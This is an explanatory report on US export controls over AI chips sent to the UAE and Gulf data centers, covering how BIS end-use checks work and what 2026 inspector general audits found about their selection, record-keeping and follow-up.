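# US export-control checks and data-center authorizations in the Gulf as a form of inspection

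## US export controls on AI chips and the data centers of the Gulf

The United States restricts exports of the most powerful AI chips and sends officials abroad to check whether exported goods are where their buyers promised to keep them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, does both under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). It licenses and polices exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Since 2024 it has also offered or granted standing approvals to foreign data centers, where companies train and run AI models. Some of these approvals require security measures, reporting and on-site review.

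The United States uses both visits and approvals in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The country plans one of the largest AI data-center projects outside the United States, and US officials have worried for years about where chips sent there might end up and who might use them.

### Why US rules follow a chip abroad

US authority over a chip continues after it leaves the country. In *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, BIS claims jurisdiction over all US-origin items "wherever located". It also claims jurisdiction over foreign-made goods if controlled US parts make up more than a set share of their value. That share is 25% for most destinations and 10% for a few, such as Iran, but for some goods any amount is enough.

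The EAR also cover certain foreign-made "direct products" of American technology or software, so a chip can need a US license even if it has never been in the United States. This matters for AI chips because factories in Taiwan make most of them. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), counts more than a dozen direct-product rules, each for particular items, countries or companies.

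The rules also apply to a chip after delivery. They cover the first export, any "reexport" from one foreign country to another, and any transfer within a country to a new user or for a new use. General Prohibition 10 also bars anyone who knows that a violation has occurred in connection with an item from selling, storing, financing, servicing or using it. Morgan Lewis points out that this covers nearly everything that can happen to a chip in its working life.

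Whether a chip subject to the EAR needs an export license depends on its performance, destination, user and purpose. BIS sorts countries into lettered groups, and the UAE was in group D:4, which exists because of concerns about missile technology. When BIS widened its chip controls in 2023 to stop China from buying through third countries, it applied them to all of D:4, including the UAE. BIS took the UAE out of the group in July 2026 but kept the license requirement there for every recipient it had not approved.

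US law can forbid an American company to ship chips, and it can punish a foreign company by cutting off its supply. It does not give US officers the right to enter a data center in Abu Dhabi, because the building is on Emirati territory.

### License, exception and standing authorization

A license is BIS's permission for a particular transaction. The exporter applies by telling the agency what it wants to ship, how much, to whom and for what purpose. BIS can refuse, or it can agree and attach conditions.

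BIS's *Part 740* defines a license exception as an authorization to export, under stated conditions, items that would otherwise require a license. Because the regulations already grant this permission, the exporter does not apply for it. The exporter decides for itself that the shipment qualifies, enters the exception's code in any export filing the law requires, and keeps the records. By using the exception, it certifies that it has met the terms. BIS can revoke any exception without notice, and it can stop a shipment or order its return while the goods are in transit.

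License exceptions can also depend on end-use checks, in which US officials visit a foreign party to an export. If BIS cannot confirm the party's good faith through such a check, it can put the party on a public register, the Unverified List. Exporters then cannot use license exceptions for any deal in which that party takes part.

Under a standing authorization, BIS vets a named end user, the party abroad that finally receives and uses the item, and suppliers can then ship to it repeatedly without separate licenses. The Data Center Validated End User authorization of 2024 (Data Center VEU) follows this model. The approved-entity list, which BIS drew up in July 2026 in Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the EAR, follows it more loosely. It names recipients in the UAE that may receive AI chips without a license, trade under a license exception called Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), or both.

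The form of permission determines when BIS can examine a sale. When a company applies for permission, BIS sees the details of the sale while it can still refuse. Under a standing authorization, BIS has agreed in advance, and anything it later learns about the chips must come from export filings, the companies' own reports, intelligence or site visits.

### Diversion and remote access

Diversion means moving an exported item to a place, user or use that the United States did not authorize. In a simple case, a dealer in the Gulf buys a pallet of servers and sends it on to China. The UAE's ports and airports make it a convenient place to do this. BIS's July 2026 rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, calls the country a "critical global commercial and logistics hub" and describes the bureau's work with Emirati authorities to keep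 illicit procurement networks from exploiting the same trade and transport links.

BIS published a list of warning signs for exporters in May 2025, several of which Morgan Lewis quotes. An exporter should be wary if it cannot find out where the buyer will install the chips, or if the data center cannot affirm that it has the power, cooling and floor space to run them. A buyer without the facilities to run the chips is probably buying them for someone else.

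Remote access is the use of chips over a network by a customer who never possesses them. Cloud companies ordinarily provide this by renting out computing power. A Chinese firm that cannot lawfully buy an advanced chip might therefore rent time on one in Abu Dhabi and train a model there, while the chip stays where the exporter said it would be.

US law is looser on access to foreign data centers than on hardware. As Morgan Lewis notes, no general embargo bars Chinese customers from using these facilities. Instead, "catch-all" provisions require a license when a party knows that an item will be used for certain purposes, including military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a company cannot protect itself by declining to ask. BIS therefore treats it as a warning sign when a cloud provider cannot affirm that its users are headquartered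 outside China. It also advises exporters to examine more closely any data center able to run more than 10 megawatts of advanced servers, because a site of that size could train large models for someone else.

The first phase of the planned campus in Abu Dhabi is to have 200 megawatts, twenty times that threshold. For a project of this kind, smuggling is arguably a smaller worry than the renting out of computing power, which is the campus's purpose. Owners who smuggled a few truckloads of chips would risk losing their supply.

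The two governments addressed both risks when they announced the campus. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the UAE commits to "stringent measures" against diversion, and the two countries promise to work together on know-your-customer checks, in which a provider verifies who its customers are. The announcement reserves the computing power for American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers. It does not specify who would verify that these terms are met, or how.

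### The companies and the campus

G42 is the main Emirati company involved, and Core42 is its cloud company. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. A visit to G42 is therefore close to a visit to the Emirati state.

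Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024 and runs cloud data centers in the UAE. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the first part of the new campus. MGX is an Abu Dhabi company that invests in AI and data centers. Its consortium with the American asset manager BlackRock has bought Aligned, a US data-center company, in a deal that valued Aligned at $40 billion, as Rahman reported in *BlackRock-MGX consortium commits $5bn for Aligned Data Centres after closing acquisition* (2026). Humain is Saudi Arabia's counterpart to G42. The kingdom's Public Investment Fund backs it, and it plans more than 6 gigawatts of computing capacity in Saudi Arabia, according to the Saudi daily الاقتصادية (Al-Eqtisadiah), in *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026).

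President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, attended the unveiling of the UAE–US campus on May 15, 2025. The campus was planned to have 5 gigawatts of data centers on 10 square miles of Abu Dhabi; one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. G42 would build the campus, and American companies would help operate it. The first gigawatt, a $30 billion project, is called Stargate UAE. The chip designer Nvidia is to supply it with GB300 systems, according to *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), an official Emirati statement on mohamedbinzayed.ae.

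The research group Epoch AI, which tracks large data centers, expects G42 to own the chips at Stargate UAE and OpenAI to use them. If so, remote access will be normal there, and the only concern is who else gets it. In *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, Epoch AI estimates that the first 200 megawatts of capacity will provide as much computing power as 253,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the standard AI chip of 2023.

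Probably none of this was running by late 2026. In its update of November 23, Epoch AI put the operating capacity at zero megawatts and projected that the first two buildings would reach 200 megawatts in December. It estimated both figures from the pace of construction, because its latest satellite image of the site dated from November 2025.

The companies had meanwhile pushed back their own target dates. Kamel's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025) reported a third-quarter target, which had slipped to "before the end of this year" in TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). At the end of October, G42 still expected the first 200 megawatts in 2026 but had not named a specific day, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. Epoch AI's median estimate for the full gigawatt is January 2028.

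War may also change the plan. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The Straits Times reported that people familiar with the project expected the first phase to go ahead with added protection and the rest to become a network of sites across the country. Officials were considering putting some facilities underground and the most sensitive ones inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned. If the plan is revised this way, anyone inspecting the chips will have to visit many sites, some of which will be military secrets.

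### Timeline

- October 2023: BIS extends its license requirements for AI chips to the Gulf states.
- October 2024: BIS creates the Data Center VEU.
- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide system for rationing AI chips by country.
- May 13, 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and means to rescind it.
- May 15, 2025: The United States and the UAE announce a technology framework and the 5-gigawatt campus.
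- November 2025: The Commerce Department approves large chip exports to G42 and Humain.
- July 10, 2026: BIS lets approved recipients in the UAE receive AI chips without a license.

### A visit or an inspection?

BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE, one of a small corps of officers at US embassies and consulates who carry out most end-use checks. Like a nuclear inspector, the officer comes from outside to a guarded building, compares the equipment with a declaration, asks questions and writes a report. But a nuclear inspector has a right to enter under an agreement that the host state has signed, which also sets out what happens if the state refuses access. The export control officer acts for one government, under that government's own trade rules, and checks goods that a company bought. These differences raise the question of whether a US official's visit to an Emirati data center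 is an inspection.

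## How an end-use check works

An end-use check covers a single export transaction and ends with a rating. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency on firearms exports, BIS can check any foreign party to the transaction, including a purchaser or a freight forwarder. The choice of party matters because a check on a freight forwarder may confirm that it passes goods on properly without showing where they ended up.

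### Before the license and after delivery

A pre-license check takes place while the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is deciding on a license application. *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, the part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) on license applications, gives the check two purposes: to establish who the recipient is and whether it is reliable, and to substantiate what the applicant told BIS. BIS normally has 90 days to resolve an application or refer it to the president. Days spent on a check do not count toward that limit if officials meet short deadlines for requesting it and reporting the results. If the end user or its government prevents the check, BIS takes that into account in its decision, so a buyer who wants the goods has good reason to allow the check.

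A post-shipment verification takes place after the goods have left the United States. The officer visits the recipient to confirm that it can account for them and is using them as intended. GAO notes that BIS can also check controlled goods shipped without a license, for example under a license exception. Approved recipients in the UAE have not needed licenses for AI chips since July 2026. BIS therefore has no application from them to review in a pre-license check, but it can still ask to see the chips once they arrive.

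Each kind of end-use check covers one transaction, and the findings go to BIS. A company audit, by contrast, usually covers a firm's accounts or its whole compliance system over a long period, and the firm often pays for it.

An end-use check also differs from a customs inspection. Customs officers examine cargo at their own country's border and can hold it there, but an officer making a post-shipment verification arrives after the goods have cleared the border and cannot impound them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* counts the two activities separately, listing 705 detentions and 232 seizures alongside the bureau's end-use checks for fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025).

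Police with a warrant can enter without the owner's consent, but an export control officer whom a company turns away can only leave and report it. This difference is easy to miss because most export control officers have worked in law enforcement. At a US embassy, however, they serve as commercial officers, and BIS officials described end-use checks to GAO as "compliance actions", consistent with the embassy's other work outside law enforcement.

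### The five steps

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) divides a check into targeting, scheduling, inspection, documentation and reporting. The officer who makes the visit is responsible for only some of these steps. An export compliance specialist, an analyst in BIS's Office of Enforcement Analysis, starts the check and writes it up.

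In the targeting step, the specialist searches shipping records, license files and intelligence reports for risky shipments, buyers and destinations. BIS's annual targeting strategy prioritizes high-risk dual-use goods, emerging technologies and regions of strategic concern. A buyer unknown to BIS, an odd shipping route or damaging information on an internal watch list may attract attention. The specialist then submits a proposed check for approval.

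The specialist then notifies the foreign government, the company or both that a check is coming. Whoever will make the visit arranges it with the US embassy and the host government. BIS guidance allows 14 days for a pre-license check and 60 days for a post-shipment verification, counted from the request. The company therefore usually knows about the visit in advance, which helps it find the right papers and people but also gives a dishonest company time to prepare.

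Meanwhile the specialist asks the exporter for documents that the officer can compare with what is on site. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General lists the papers that specialists try to obtain:

- the face of the export license, with all its conditions
- the export declaration, or the matching record in the government's electronic filing system
- shipping documents, such as an air waybill or bill of lading, a purchase order or an invoice
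- a description of the product, with technical specifications or pictures if possible

BIS does not require specialists to obtain all of this. If the file lacks the license conditions, the officer can still check whether the goods are present, but has little basis for judging whether the company is using them as BIS required. The company should know the conditions, because the EAR require a license applicant to pass them on to the parties they bind.

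For the inspection, the officer goes to the shipment's final destination, looks for the goods, asks about their use and collects evidence. The officer then writes a trip report and recommends a rating, and may attach photographs, emails and shipping documents. BIS's standard procedure also calls for a short description of the facility and what the officer did or learned there.

The specialist documents the result in BIS's case-management system and sends it to a supervisor, who decides the final rating and closes the check. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026), the deadline is ten days after the officer's findings arrive if the result is favorable and five days if it is not. The supervisor has normally not seen the site, so the quality of the decision depends on the trip report and the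 evidence attached to it.

In the last step, which BIS calls reporting, the specialist carries out whatever follow-up the rating requires.

### Favorable, unfavorable, unverified

| Rating | Meaning | What the specialist does next |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable | The end user is using the item in full compliance with the license and US rules | Nothing further |
| Unfavorable | There are signs of a violation, such as unauthorized use or diversion | Adds the party to the watch list and opens an investigative lead |
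| Unverified | The officer could not complete the check | Adds the party to the watch list and may nominate it for the Unverified List |

These definitions suit a post-shipment verification best. Before shipment there is no item to inspect, so a favorable rating can only mean that BIS considers the party a reliable recipient of US goods.

BIS's internal watch list flags a party so that licensing staff look more closely at any later application that names it. An investigative lead opens a preliminary inquiry into whether someone has broken the rules and whether BIS should start a criminal or administrative case. Officials told GAO that an unfavorable check can also lead BIS to refuse applications, revoke licenses or remove a party from a license.

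An unverified rating can mean that the company refused to cooperate, moved without telling anyone, or lost track of the goods. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General describes one case in which a company did not answer the request for a check and had no premises in Hong Kong, where the recipient was supposed to be.

Checks that officers cannot complete can outnumber the violations they find. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, officers made 676 checks that BIS linked mainly to Russia or Belarus. BIS rated 544 favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified. It cited the unfavorable and unverified checks, almost a fifth of the total, as evidence that checks work. These results show that the visits turn up problems, but they don't give a violation rate for exports in general, because specialists had picked these transactions for their risk and most of the problems were checks that officers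 could not complete.

The follow-up rules may also give a company that has diverted goods a reason not to cooperate. The specialist must open an investigative lead if the officer finds proof of diversion. But if the officer can't find the goods, BIS's rules require only a watch-list entry, and nomination to the Unverified List is discretionary.

### What Unverified List status costs

*Restrictions on exports, reexports and transfers (in-country)*, the section of the online federal regulations (eCFR) that governs the Unverified List, allows BIS to add a foreign party to the list when it cannot complete a check satisfactorily for reasons outside the US government's control. The rule gives three examples: the party cannot show what became of the goods, BIS cannot confirm that the party exists, or the host government does not cooperate, so a company can be listed through no fault of its own.

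Listing makes trade with the company slower and more visible but does not ban it. Since the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2013), exporters have had to file an electronic record of every export involving a listed party. Listing also rules out license exceptions, so an Emirati company that trades in controlled goods under one of them, STA, would lose that route while it stayed on the list.

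For goods that need no license, the exporter must also obtain a signed statement from the listed party. In it, someone with authority to bind the company declares where the goods are going, who will use them and for what. The signatory promises not to divert them and agrees to hand over export records on request. The company also agrees to cooperate with end-use checks on any item subject to the EAR in its transactions over the past five years, including by giving full and accurate information about where those items are now.

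This last promise comes close to a standing duty to admit inspectors. But BIS requires it only from companies it has failed to verify, and only when they want more American goods. Some suppliers will presumably avoid the paperwork by choosing another customer, which may be the most serious consequence for these companies.

A company usually gets off the list by letting BIS complete a check. The company must request removal in writing and supply evidence that it is legitimate and reliable. If the host government prevents the check, BIS can accept other proof. In October 2024, BIS removed a Saudi company after verifying the company's good faith, according to the website FinIntegrity.

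### Nearly all checks come after delivery

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reported completing 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025. Of these, 1,786 (97%) were post-shipment verifications, carried out after the goods had shipped, and 54 were pre-license checks.

The total has grown quickly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026 President’s Budget Request* put the previous year's figure at just over 1,440 checks, in 60 countries. The number of visits before shipment has hardly changed since fiscal year 2018, when BIS made 55, out of slightly more than 1,000 checks, according to the compliance vendor Visual Compliance. All the growth since then has been in checks after shipment.

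Pre-license checks have become rare. In calendar year 2025, BIS processed about 30,500 license applications and made fewer than one pre-license check for every 500. For the rest, it relied on documents, intelligence and what it already knew about the parties.

There is a case for concentrating on checks after delivery. An officer who visits a data center before shipment can see the building, power supply and cooling, and can ask about customers. But a company that looks sound at that point can still sell its servers a few months later, and an officer can see whether the chips are there only after they have been delivered.

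BIS has less leverage after a post-shipment verification than after a pre-license check. If a pre-license check goes badly, BIS refuses the license and the chips stay with the exporter. If a post-shipment verification goes badly, the chips are already abroad, possibly in a third country. BIS can still investigate, fine the exporter and cut off future supplies. Losing future supplies is a serious threat to a company that needs new chips every year, but a much weaker one to a shell company set up to make one purchase.

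### Who makes the visits

Export control officers made about 1,600 checks in fiscal year 2025, or about 88% of the total. In mid-2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security counted 12 officers abroad, in ten cities including Dubai and Ottawa, but the one in Ottawa is an analyst who, according to GAO, does not make checks. If the other 11 shared the work equally, each made roughly 150 checks in the year, or about three a week.

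The officers also teach foreign companies about US export rules and maintain relations with host governments. Their territories are large. By late 2024, the officer in Dubai was covering Kenya, Mauritius and the Seychelles as well as countries closer to the Gulf.

Kessler (2026), the under secretary who heads BIS, testified to Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* that the bureau had 25 enforcement officials overseas in July 2026, and asked for money to raise the number to 65. Kessler did not say how many of them make end-use checks.

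Where BIS has no resident officer, it mostly sends teams of agents from the United States for about two weeks at a time, under its Sentinel Program. The agents know the export rules and how to investigate, but usually don't know the country. They have to book visits weeks ahead, which makes the 14-day deadline for a pre-license check hard to meet. In fiscal years 2021 to 2023, Sentinel teams made just four pre-license checks on firearms and related items.

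BIS generally pays for these trips only after Congress has passed its annual budget, so most take place between May and September. During those three fiscal years, the government ran on stopgap funding for 345 days, almost a third of the time. GAO found that Sentinel teams made about 38% of the firearms checks in this period, resident officers about 55% and diplomats about 7%. These shares cannot be applied to AI chips, because many of the countries that buy American firearms have no resident officer.

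BIS turns to diplomats when neither an officer nor a Sentinel team is available. It first asks trade officers from the International Trade Administration, the Commerce Department agency that promotes American exports, and then State Department staff. BIS officials told GAO they request this help as a "favor". Diplomats live in the region and know how business works there, but generally have no experience in criminal investigation. Even so, most of the firearms checks they made were pre-license checks, which BIS officials consider the riskiest kind because the sale depends on the result.

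Another problem is that trade officers' job is to help American companies sell, and an unfavorable check can stop a sale. In 11 of the 14 firearms checks that trade officers made or assisted with, the officer was also responsible for recruiting foreign buyers to an American gun show. The Commerce Department accepted that this may be a conflict of duties, but did not accept that export control officers face one when they help with trade promotion. GAO maintained that they can.

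The dispute is relevant to the Gulf, where an export control officer reports locally to the Commerce Department's senior commercial officer, who belongs to the International Trade Administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also has a stake in the sales, since it credits itself with an important role in negotiating the AI deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia. An officer who reported that an Emirati data center had diverted chips would be bringing bad news to a department that had promoted the deal. This doesn't prove that officers are lenient, but their checks are less independent than an outside inspectorate's would be.

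### One shipment from selection to rating

Suppose an American company ships 500 AI servers to a data center in Abu Dhabi. The buyer is not on the approved-entity list, so the exporter needed a license. BIS granted one on the condition that the servers stay at the named site and that no company headquartered in China uses them. The example is invented, but the procedure is the one BIS uses.

A specialist reviewing export records notices that the buyer is new to BIS and that the servers traveled through an unusual chain of freight companies, so the specialist proposes a post-shipment verification. Once a supervisor approves it, the specialist asks the exporter for the license, the export filing, the air waybill, the invoice and a technical description with pictures. The pictures are useful because the officer who inspects the servers may also inspect very different goods, such as machine parts.

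The specialist notifies the Emirati authorities and the data center. The export control officer in Dubai agrees on a date with them through the US embassy, and has 60 days from the request to make the visit.

At the site, the officer compares the servers with the invoice and the description. If the paperwork lists serial numbers, the officer can check some of the machines against it. The officer also asks who rents the computing power and requests supporting documents. The condition about Chinese users is harder to check than the one about location, because a server looks the same whoever is using it.

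If all 500 servers are there and the customer records fit the license, the officer recommends a favorable rating.

If the officer finds only 420 servers, the rating depends on what happened to the other 80. Suppose a delivery note shows that the data center sold them to a trading company in Sharjah. The servers are still in the UAE, but the license did not allow the transfer, so the officer recommends an unfavorable rating. The specialist adds the data center to the watch list and opens an investigative lead. Investigators may then look into the trading company and what the exporter knew, while BIS considers whether to revoke the license.

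If the manager says the 80 missing servers are in a second building, where a customer does not admit visitors, the officer has no proof that they were diverted or that they are there, so the check ends as unverified. The specialist puts the data center on the watch list and may nominate it for the Unverified List. If BIS lists it, the owner can get it removed by showing the officer the missing servers in the second building during a later check.

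In each case the officer writes a trip report, the specialist enters the result, and the supervisor settles the rating. A favorable rating closes the file, but it describes only what the officer saw on the day of the visit. If the owner moves 80 servers to Sharjah a month later, BIS will find out only if it checks again or learns of the move some other way.

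## What auditors found about end-use checks

BIS staff have often departed from this procedure. The Commerce Department's inspector general, an independent watchdog inside the department, published two audits of end-use checks in 2026. These audits are the best public evidence on how well the checks work. The auditors read files and interviewed staff but did not revisit the sites, so they could judge how BIS handled a result but not whether the officer had assessed the site correctly. Neither audit examined data centers in the UAE.

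### Russia and Belarus: selection, records and follow-up

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General published the first audit in May 2026. It covered the 676 checks that BIS linked mainly to Russia or Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. BIS was refusing licenses for high-risk goods to both countries, so its specialists concentrated on goods that might reach Russia or Belarus through other countries. The auditors reviewed 157 of the checks: all 38 rated unfavorable, all 94 rated unverified, and 25 of the 544 rated favorable, which they chose by judgment. They also interviewed the eight specialists who selected the checks and the supervisors who approved them.

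This sample includes every check with a bad result, so it is a good test of how BIS followed up on them. However, 84% of the files the auditors read came from those checks, which makes the sample a poor guide to how common a fault was across all 676 checks.

The eight specialists had no common way of choosing shipments to check. BIS's targeting strategy is supposed to guide them, but most did not know about it or did not use it. One searched for transactions from the past 12 months, while another went back five years. None did a risk assessment or kept records of the analysis behind their choices.

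Specialists did much of the work manually, searching millions of shipping records with filters and spreadsheets, a task one senior official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack". They worked this way because BIS had designed its case-management system to track investigations, and it could not combine data from other sources or suggest shipments to check. Some new specialists lacked the clearance to search certain export databases and worked from spreadsheets that colleagues gave them.

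For 111 of the 157 checks (71%), the case-management system lacked shipping records or evidence from the visit. Specialists later produced documents for 79 of these, but for seven they could find nothing, not even the officer's trip report. Only 25 of the 157 checks were favorable, so at least 86 of the incomplete files were for unfavorable checks, where an investigator would most need the evidence. Supervisors sometimes decided a rating without seeing the photographs, emails or shipping papers the officer had brought back.

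BIS was also slow to act on bad results. Specialists had opened no investigative lead for 7 of the 38 unfavorable checks. They put 26 of the parties in the 94 unverified checks on the internal watch list promptly, 53 late and 15 not at all. The longest delay was 706 days, and they added 19 of the parties only after the auditors had asked about them.

BIS added none of these 29 parties from fiscal year 2022 to its public Unverified List, and only 8 of the 65 from 2023. Nomination is optional, but specialists admitted that they should have nominated the parties in 19 cases. One was the company without premises in Hong Kong, which the officer had recommended for listing. BIS blamed staff turnover and the workload that followed the new sanctions. Exporters use the public list to screen customers, so their screening does not flag a company that BIS failed to verify and did not list.

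The auditors had also planned to assess how BIS prosecutes violators, but dropped this because BIS had closed only 7 of the 290 Russia and Belarus cases it had opened, and a case generally takes four to five years.

### China and Hong Kong: visits that never took place

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General published a second, narrower audit in June 2026. The auditors examined whether BIS completed its post-shipment verifications in China and Hong Kong on time and acted on the results. They reviewed all 642 verifications that BIS approved in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, rather than a sample.

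The auditors found 99 verifications still open in the system. In 23 of them, no officer had made the visit. In most of the other 76, an officer had visited, but the specialist had not rated the result and sent it to a supervisor. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year, including 8 for two years or more. Because of these delays, BIS had failed to open investigative leads in 5 cases and had left Chinese parties off the watch list in 13.

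BIS managers learned about the backlog from the auditors. The case-management system does not alert anyone to an overdue check, so a supervisor has to open each file to find out the check's status. BIS intends to overhaul the whole system, so it does not plan to add alerts.

The goods covered by the 23 missed checks were worth $1.75 million, or about $76,000 per check. The lapse therefore reflects poor management more than a large loss of technology. But BIS uses the same system to track checks on far more valuable shipments.

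### Why a share of all exports misleads

The auditors compared the 642 verifications with all US exports to China and Hong Kong over the same five years, about 9.35 million. That is roughly one verification for every 14,600 exports.

| Fiscal year | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Verifications | One verification per |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | 18,600 exports |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | 24,600 exports |
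| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | 32,600 exports |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | 8,000 exports |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | 10,300 exports |

In the May audit, the auditors made a similar comparison for exports worldwide. They concluded that checking less than 1% of exports gives no assurance that the checks reduce the threat.

These figures are a poor guide to AI chips. The count includes every export, whatever its value or risk, and most goods under the EAR do not generally need a license. AI servers, by contrast, go to a few buyers in very large shipments. In a March 2026 press release, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the Department of Justice alleged that one company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025, and that the defendants diverted at least $510 million of these to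 China in a few weeks. The $510 million is about 6,700 times the average value of the shipments that BIS failed to check in China.

Suppose a country receives 100 American shipments in a year. One contains AI servers worth $500 million, and the other 99 contain machine parts worth $10,000 each. Officers who check every shipment of parts but not the servers will have covered 99% of the shipments but only 0.2% of the value.

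A better measure for AI chips would be the share of exported computing power that officers have located and how recently they located it. BIS's annual totals count checks and countries, so they don't show either.

### BIS's reply

BIS accepted four of the six recommendations that the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General made in May. It agreed to write down how specialists should choose and document checks, train them and their supervisors, select shipments systematically, and make sure supervisors confirm the follow-up before they close a file. It rejected recommendation 3, a study of what it would cost to replace manual work with automated tools, because it was already introducing these tools as funding allowed. The auditors were satisfied with that answer.

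The main dispute was over recommendation 6, that BIS assess how many high-risk shipments it needs to check. BIS answered that the number depends on the administration's changing priorities and on whether export control officers can get access for the visits. It argued that an "arbitrary number" would tempt staff to rush through checks to meet a metric. The auditors called this reply nonresponsive and asked BIS to reconsider, pointing out that it already sets a yearly target for checks and that Congress had just provided money to hire more officers.

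BIS has reason to worry about quotas, since an officer who needs to reach a number will prefer checking ten small offices to spending a week in one data center. But the auditors asked for an estimate of how much checking is enough, which BIS could make without giving any officer a quota. Without that estimate, neither BIS nor Congress can tell whether 1,840 checks a year are too few.

BIS also sent technical comments objecting to the auditors' comparison with total exports. It said that the vast majority of US exports fall outside its jurisdiction and that many others, such as farm goods, do not justify a national-security check. The point about risk is sound, but the claim about jurisdiction seems inconsistent with the broad reach of the EAR.

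BIS pointed out that it had set up three of its ten overseas posts only in 2022. It argued that the number of officers and the money for Sentinel trips limit how many checks it can make, and therefore how far they can reduce the threat. The auditors replied that a shortage of staff makes careful selection more important.

BIS's last comment was that almost 20% of the Russia and Belarus checks were unfavorable or unverified, which it took as proof that the checks work. The auditors' summary of this comment calls these results "unfavorable outcomes", but only 5.6% of the 676 checks were unfavorable. Neither percentage can show that specialists made good choices about which shipments to check, because BIS has no comparison group, such as randomly picked shipments. The auditors considered all of BIS's comments and did not change their findings.

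BIS also accepted both recommendations in the June audit. Supervisors are to track each verification from approval to closure and report regularly to the head of export enforcement. But BIS disputed the finding that it "has not taken adequate action" on exports to China and Hong Kong. It told the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General that end-use checks are only one part of its enforcement work, and that the current administration was fixing weaknesses left by the last one. The auditors replied that end-use checks are the main way BIS verifies that exported goods have not been diverted.

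### Older faults and a larger staff

The weaknesses predate the last administration. *Lack of Defined Processes and Procedures Impede Efforts* (2020), by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, covers checks from fiscal years 2015 to 2017. Auditors interviewed six of BIS's seven specialists and found that each used a different method to choose what to check, looking back anywhere from one month to three years. For 46% of the 3,106 completed checks, the case-management system showed the same opening and closing date, so managers could not tell how long the work had taken. Another 27 checks had results but no final rating. Two of those involved goods exported in 2010 and 2011, for which the usual five-year limit on prosecution had probably expired.

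In response, BIS promised to write standard procedures. For their May 2026 report, the auditors read the resulting guides and found instructions for entering data but little help with choosing risky shipments to check. This history is a reason to wait for results before giving BIS credit for its latest promises.

Staff shortages explain some of the problems. In a June 2025 review of BIS's workforce, GAO found that 52 of the bureau's 585 funded positions were vacant at the end of fiscal year 2024. Enforcement positions had grown by 44% since 2013, from 171 to 247. End-use checks had grown by a similar 46% between 2013 and 2023, but enforcement staff had also begun enforcing new controls on Russia and China.

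GAO also found that BIS had made no long-term workforce plan since 2016. BIS said it had used a staffing model for a 2024 assessment, but the material it gave GAO did not include the model. The Commerce Department agreed that BIS should draw up a long-term plan. Until BIS does so, it lacks a firm estimate of how many staff it needs and how many checks it needs to make.

Staffing grew in 2026. BIS had 12 officers abroad and wanted 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), and by July 2026 it had 25 enforcement officials abroad. Kessler put the enforcement budget for fiscal year 2026 at $122 million, up from the $87 million that Peters, the head of export enforcement, reported for 2025. In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (2026), Peters thanked Congress for the additional money but said that resources were still "spread thin".

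For fiscal year 2027, BIS asked for $301 million for enforcement and an increase from 299 positions to 669. The request includes 40 more export control officers, according to Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027*. These officers make up the entire planned increase in officials abroad, so most of the 25 officials already there are probably export control officers too.

The auditors found most of the faults in the work of the specialists and supervisors who select checks and process the results. More officers can make more visits or spend longer at each site, but every additional visit produces another trip report for these staff to file, rate and act on.

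### What carries over to the UAE

BIS handles checks in the UAE with the same case-management system and the same kind of supervisory review, so the problems with records and follow-up probably exist there too. The percentages do not apply to the UAE, because most of the Russia and Belarus files were for checks with bad results and both audits cover years before the largest chip approvals for the Gulf.

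Choosing what to check should be easier in the UAE than it was for goods bound for Russia, when specialists had to pick out a few suspicious shipments among millions. The approved buyers of AI chips in the UAE are on a published list, and the biggest deliveries are meant for a site that anyone can monitor on satellite images.

Poor follow-up could do more harm with approved recipients, which do not apply for licenses to receive AI chips. A watch-list entry would not hold up their next delivery, so BIS would have to take another step to interrupt deliveries.

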